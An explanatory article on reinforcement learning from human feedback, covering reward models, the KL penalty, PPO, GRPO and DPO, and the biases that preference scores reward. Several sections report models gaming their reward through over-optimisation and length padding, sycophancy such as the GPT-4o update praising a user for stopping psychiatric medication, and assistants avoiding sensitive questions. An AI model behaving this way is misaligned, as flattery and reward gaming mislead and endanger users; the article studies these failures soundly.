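# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Attribute-Based Rewards for Language Models

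## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. For language models, people usually compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best. A separate model learns from these choices to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The method became widely known through ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models whose developers have used it since.

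Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, so a newly pretrained model simply continues whatever text it receives. In Lambert's example, it may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers want a good answer instead. For most prompts, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer.

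Standard RLHF reduces everything people liked or disliked about an answer to a single reward score for the whole text. Later designs score attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy separately, reward individual sentences, or check the answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. These designs change how the reward is produced, but much of the training method is the same.

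### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern that later pipelines extend. OpenAI began with GPT-3, a pretrained model. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer prompts and produces the starting point for the later stages of training.

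Next, models write several answers to each of a larger set of prompts. For InstructGPT, this set held 33,000 prompts, most from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. This is faster than judging pairs one by one, since ranking four answers gives six pairs with a known winner and ranking nine gives 36.

The rankings then train the reward model. It starts as a copy of the supervised model, but its final layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

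Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy, which is the language model in training, receives one of 31,000 prompts, writes a complete answer and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model takes the place of human judges at this stage because reinforcement learning requires a great many judgements, and human judgement is slow and expensive. Developers can collect new comparisons of the newest policy's answers and repeat the process, although most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from the supervised models.

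### From choices to scores

A comparison yields a winner, and the reward model has to yield a number. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

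If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the odds of a win.

Training runs this formula backwards. For each pair, with $y_w$ the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they passed over, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

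where $x$ is the prompt. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising choice pulls harder on the scores than an expected one. Pairs from a single ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in one pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

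The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the data can determine only differences. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the predicted choices, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this amount can even vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish that an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 2 on another. Developers choose the shift by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

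A gap of 1 means 73% agreement and a gap of 3 means 95%, so the gap measures how predictably people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices produces a wider gap than an important one that readers disagree about. Each comparison records which answer the reader chose but not why. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose comparisons they were trained on with about 72% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with about 70%.

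### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A policy that simply maximised the reward model's score would drift towards text unlike anything the contractors had judged, where the score is a guess. RLHF therefore adds a KL penalty, a charge that grows with the statistical distance between the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the supervised model. The full objective is

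$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

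This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for A and $0.2 \times e \approx 0.544$ for B, and dividing by their sum gives B a probability of 0.40. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 turns $e$ into $e^2$, and B rises to 0.65.

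The policy chooses B with a probability of only 0.40, even though B scores higher, because raising it further would increase the penalty more than the reward. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that always chose B would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net of −0.61. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives a net of 0.20. Choosing B with probability 0.40 gives about 0.30, the highest possible net.

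Under the formula, the optimal policy only reweights answers that the reference model could already give, so an answer with zero probability there keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The outcome also depends on $\beta$ as much as on what people prefer. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's, then under Bradley–Terry 27 people in 100 would choose A, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives B more than 99.9% of the time.

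### Three ways to carry out the update

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a real language model, so training has to approach the optimum in another way.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, for simulated robots and Atari games. In a language model, the policy samples an answer, and another network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect at each token. The advantage $A$ is roughly the amount by which the actual result beat that estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. To limit the size of these changes, it maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A$, where $\rho$ is the token's new probability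 divided by its old one. At the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10 adds nothing more to this objective once its new probability passes 0.12, so one lucky sample cannot move the policy far. On seven robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. In RLHF, the reward model's score normally arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token.

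Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the value model. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token carries a score. GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage

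$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Four answers with rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 10 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, which suits a reward model whose scores are meaningful only as differences. Doubling the rewards also leaves the advantages unchanged, which causes problems when several rewards are summed. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* reports that training with groups of 64 answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

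Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the optimal policy for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. With $q(y)$ as the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it, the loss is

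$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big).$$

The two-answer example shows that the reward gap can be recovered from the optimal policy. At $\beta = 1$, that policy moved B from 0.2 to about 0.40 and A from 0.8 to about 0.60. The logarithms of the new-to-old probability ratios are about 0.70 for B and −0.30 for A, and their difference is 1, the original reward gap. A DPO-trained policy thus implicitly contains a reward model, and it rests on the same assumption that one score per answer explains people's choices.

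Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Its simplicity made it popular with groups that lacked the resources for the full RLHF pipeline. Three years later, Lambert nonetheless judged that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out", though he conceded that the advantage is hard to quantify.

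### From video games to InstructGPT

Combining a learned reward with deep reinforcement learning goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They then trained a network to fit scores to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted for an assumed 10% chance that a person answers at random. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

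The same experiments produced an early case of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this, because the comparisons then covered the agent's current behaviour.

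Work on language followed within a few years. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train policies with PPO. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for these models by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model about 65% of the time.

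InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of prompts that customers submitted. In its best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

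However, the headline comparison measures the effect of the whole pipeline, because GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to beat it, and reinforcement learning added a further gain. But performance fell on several public tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of this loss by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

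### Preference training in current pipelines

Preference training was central to InstructGPT. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, now also includes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. The name comes from Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. By Lambert's account, the recipe used about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1 on checkable problems first, then added reward models for general preferences in a final round that also included more reasoning problems.

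*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a later Ai2 model family that keeps Tülu 3's order of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, but in different proportions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reasoning version with 7 billion parameters was trained with DPO on about 200,000 pairs and then with a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The preference data also relies less on human choices. For the non-reasoning version, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a fixed heuristic chose the winners in 125,000 of the pairs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000.

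NVIDIA's October 2026 pipeline still includes RLHF by name. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and RLHF for the larger model, Super. It also describes specialist "teacher" models for video, visual tool use and alignment. The last stage, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, trains one student on its own outputs to match the specialists. Lambert counts nine such specialists behind the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. Lightning, the smaller model, gets lighter supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, with no preference stage.

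The KL penalty has become optional in the newer kind of training. The Olmo 3 runs on checkable answers left it out. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also left it out, in training that raised the model's score on a software-engineering benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. A plausible reason is that a test suite, unlike a learned reward model, does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

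Training on checkable answers (RLVR) does not remove behavior that preference training introduced. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model sides with the user regardless of the merits, more than doubled during preference training with DPO and stayed high through the RLVR that followed.

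## What a single preference score rewards

When labellers compare answers, they record which one they prefer but not why, so any attribute that influences their choice will raise an answer's score. Some of these attributes come from the developers' written instructions, and others from the labellers' own habits. The score can also reward attributes that simply tend to appear in the preferred answers.

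### What labellers are told

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to look for three qualities. A helpful answer does what the user meant to ask for, clearly and without rambling. A truthful answer neither invents details nor misleads. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say the reasons are unclear. A harmless answer avoids causing physical, psychological or social harm, including through bad real-world advice.

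These qualities can conflict. For most tasks the contractors had to put truth and harmlessness first. They could choose the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application.

However, the same contractors had put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. OpenAI left the other order to later work because it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, which depends on the application. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the finished policy. The contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about individual answers, such as whether one made up facts or gave harmful advice. But the reward model's loss uses only the rankings, so these judgements had no effect on the score.

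### How far labellers agree

Even detailed instructions leave much to judgement. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. A second group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed on 77%.

Agreement between labellers limits how well any reward model can predict a labeller's choices. Suppose labellers agreed 73% of the time overall because they were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. Even a perfect model would then match a given labeller only 73% of the time. If labellers instead split about 84 to 16 on every pair, they would still agree 73% of the time, but the limit would be 84%. InstructGPT's reward models reached about 72%, so they were either almost perfect or about 12 points below the limit, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

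Labellers agree more about some attributes than others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request, which is easy to see, but 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes work to check. Summaries can be even harder to judge. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports agreement of 0.53 on whether a summary contained any factual error, and only 0.19 on intrinsic errors, where the summary misstates its source. These figures use a different statistic, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. Some disagreement also comes from differences in values, so more careful checking would not remove it.

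### Recovering the reasons behind choices

Researchers can estimate afterwards which attributes drove people's judgements. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check 900 answers for ten kinds of error, while another group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, and factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request lowered them much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the answers contained any, so the experiment provides little evidence of how harm affects ratings.

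In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made models write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, they marked these shares of answers as containing a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
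| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers were often shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong, and the researchers were not neutral because they were testing their own hypothesis. Still, the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is large. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to reward confident mistakes. A separate score for accuracy would not automatically fix this, because these crowdworkers had already been asked directly about factual errors.

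Hosking and colleagues chose their list of errors in advance, so they could not discover a preference they had not thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learned the attributes from the data instead. They represented the difference between the two answers in each pair as numbers, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that described each pair using about four of 32 learned features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when length was held constant. Across seven datasets, these features gave on average 67% of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved.

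The preferences varied greatly between datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question also lowered it. Reddit users rewarded jokes, which HH-RLHF's labellers disliked. Developers commonly pool these datasets, and so train one score on contradictory preferences.

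These effects are correlations, and some are misleading. In Community Alignment, a dataset gathered in five countries, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The labellers were mostly centrist or left-leaning, so they probably weren't objecting to sustainability itself. The examples suggest that these answers lost because the prompts had nothing to do with it. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, even where it is relevant.

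The data also can't show a preference about something if the two answers never differ on it. The answers in PRISM, another of the seven datasets, came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so they differed more in content.

Inspecting a reward model's internal components is not yet a reliable way to learn what it rewards. The final score is a weighted sum, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each component adds to it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares these contributions with how much the score changes when a component's activity on one answer is replaced with its activity on the other answer in a pair. In two widely used reward models, components with large contributions were no more likely to have large effects (rank correlations of −0.26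 and −0.03).

### Length

Length is the best-studied of these unintended attributes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences for conversations (RLCD). Training with PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

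To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Improvement at a similar length made up 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer answers. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its answers were already close to a length limit.

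They then replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. In comparisons with the supervised model's answers, judged by language models instead of humans, the length-only policy won 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer still. The length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD without the KL penalty, which had probably kept the policy from padding its answers with repetitive text.

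Much of the length bias comes from the reward model. On WebGPT, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that longer answers won only as often as shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing left most of the correlation in place. Length isn't always a fault, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

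More recently, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reported that people showed the same preference for more verbose answers in all three datasets it covers, about twice as strongly in the MultiPref dataset as in public chatbot votes.

One later remedy, for DPO, subtracts a charge $\lambda|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length. Solving for the optimal policy as before gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l) + \lambda(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

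The policy learns less from a pair when the winner is longer, because the last term already explains part of the person's choice, and more when the winner is shorter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests a length correction of this kind. The correction changed the balance between win rate and distance from the reference model, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Other designs correct a reward model's score directly, as ArmoRM does for verbosity.

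### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examines 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to find the source of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression used these comparisons to predict which answer people preferred. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

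The same researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistaken user above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because another reward model had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while people had written the brief corrections by hand. Crowdworkers without internet access also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

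The regression on HH-RLHF did not distinguish agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

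Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So people do not generally choose flattery, although voters on an open website sometimes do. Data that rewards agreement with valid claims also carries a risk, because if most users in it are right, a reward model may learn to give agreement itself a high score.

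OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025, and within days users reported that the updated model praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

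In its account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI admitted that it had not tested adequately for sycophancy and had released the update despite concerns from internal testers. Adding a reward can change a policy's behaviour even if the existing reward stays the same. If the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one and user ratings score it 0.8 higher, their sum favours flattery by 0.3. User ratings are especially likely to favour flattery because the person giving the rating is often the one being flattered. In the misconceptions test, by contrast, crowdworkers judged answers to someone else's mistake.

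### Over-optimisation

A reward model can be fairly accurate on ordinary answers and still fail once a policy trains against it, because training pushes the policy toward answers the reward model overrates. Measuring this failure would require a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used these to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both models' scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

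They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and reward model. The constant $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ how quickly it wears off. In the first formula the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at $d = a/b$. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Beyond that, picking from more answers makes the result worse.

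The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score policies could reach, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

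Random error in the proxy score can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the gold score would then rise half as much as the proxy score, but it wouldn't fall. A fall means that the proxy's errors grow or change in kind as the policy moves towards unusual answers.

The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It made the score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Their gold model was also perfectly consistent, unlike human labellers, so the experiment measures how one model's score diverges from another's.

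DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

More recent work tracks specific behaviours as well as overall scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge model whose written criteria emphasised values such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the trained model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played down the same values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The result shows that a well-meant criterion can reward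 sycophancy, but it doesn't show that such criteria usually do.

### Better data for the same score

Many of these faults come from the labels, which developers can improve without giving up the single score. Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained and motivated labellers, or carefully combining the judgements of several labellers. Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement, which suggests that the choice of labellers, prompts and instructions matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommended checking where a dataset rewards agreement with mistaken users, then rebalancing it before training. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers, so that labellers see the unusual answers that over-optimisation produces.

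The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Movva and colleagues. They found LMArena pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and voters preferred the other, then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, below the 25% expected from guessing. Training with the reversed labels raised this to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the test.

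The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. To repair it, the researchers first had to isolate refusals as an attribute and decide that the voters were mistaken about them. Better labels also don't settle how much helpfulness to give up for a given amount of harmlessness. A single score fixes that trade-off during labelling, as InstructGPT's helpfulness-first instructions did. A developer who wants a different trade-off has to change the data and retrain the reward model.

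## Helpfulness and harmlessness as two sets of human preferences

Developers can better control a trade-off between attributes by asking people about each attribute separately. In 2022 Anthropic did this for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a single reward model on both sets of comparisons. This work produced the HH-RLHF dataset and the best-known example of two attributes in conflict. It also produced assistants that avoided sensitive questions, partly because of how Anthropic had collected the data.

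### Helpful, honest and harmless

Helpfulness and harmlessness are two of the three attributes that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used to define an aligned AI system in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The third is honesty. A helpful assistant does the task concisely, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its own abilities. Its confidence should also match its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice.

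Askell and colleagues chose these criteria because they are memorable and cover most of what people want from an assistant. They considered adding a fourth, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as intended. They acknowledged that all the criteria are somewhat subjective, and that people and cultures differ over what counts as harmful.

### Two datasets and one reward model

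Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the comparisons through live conversations. For the helpfulness data, a crowdworker asked a model for advice or help with a task, saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. For the harmlessness data, the worker red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke bad behaviour such as toxic language or help with a bank robbery, and then picked the more harmful reply. In both cases the conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked. When training the reward model on the red-teaming pairs, Anthropic counted the less harmful reply as the winner.

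Most of the experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by the quality of their writing and conversation, not by how often their choices matched other people's. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

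Anthropic did not collect a separate dataset for honesty. It told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The reward model could also score false replies highly. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a polished explanation far higher than an admission of ignorance, although the explanation gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538 and the number needed to win as 250 instead of 270. Bai and colleagues thought that methods other than human feedback would probably be better for teaching honesty.

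### Each dataset teaches the opposite of the other

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, in steps of 10%. Every mixture had the same number of comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind.

This result is stronger evidence of conflict than a score at chance would be. If helpfulness data contained no information about harm, a model trained on it would pick the less harmful reply about half the time. A score well below half means the model has learned a preference that usually favours the more harmful reply. For example, if a user asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi, a model that rewards complete and relevant answers will score working instructions above a refusal.

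A reward model trained on both datasets can do well on both, provided it can tell which kind of request it is looking at. Bai and colleagues suggested that the mixed models may do roughly this, first sorting reasonable requests from harmful ones and then scoring the reply accordingly. Larger models would be better at the sorting, which would explain why the mixture mattered less to them. The researchers also varied the weight $\lambda$ of the harmlessness data in the loss:

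$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. Average accuracy across the two tasks was better with $\lambda$ at 2 or 3 than at 1. This is unsurprising because there were about twice as many helpfulness comparisons, and a higher weight on harmlessness makes up for the difference.

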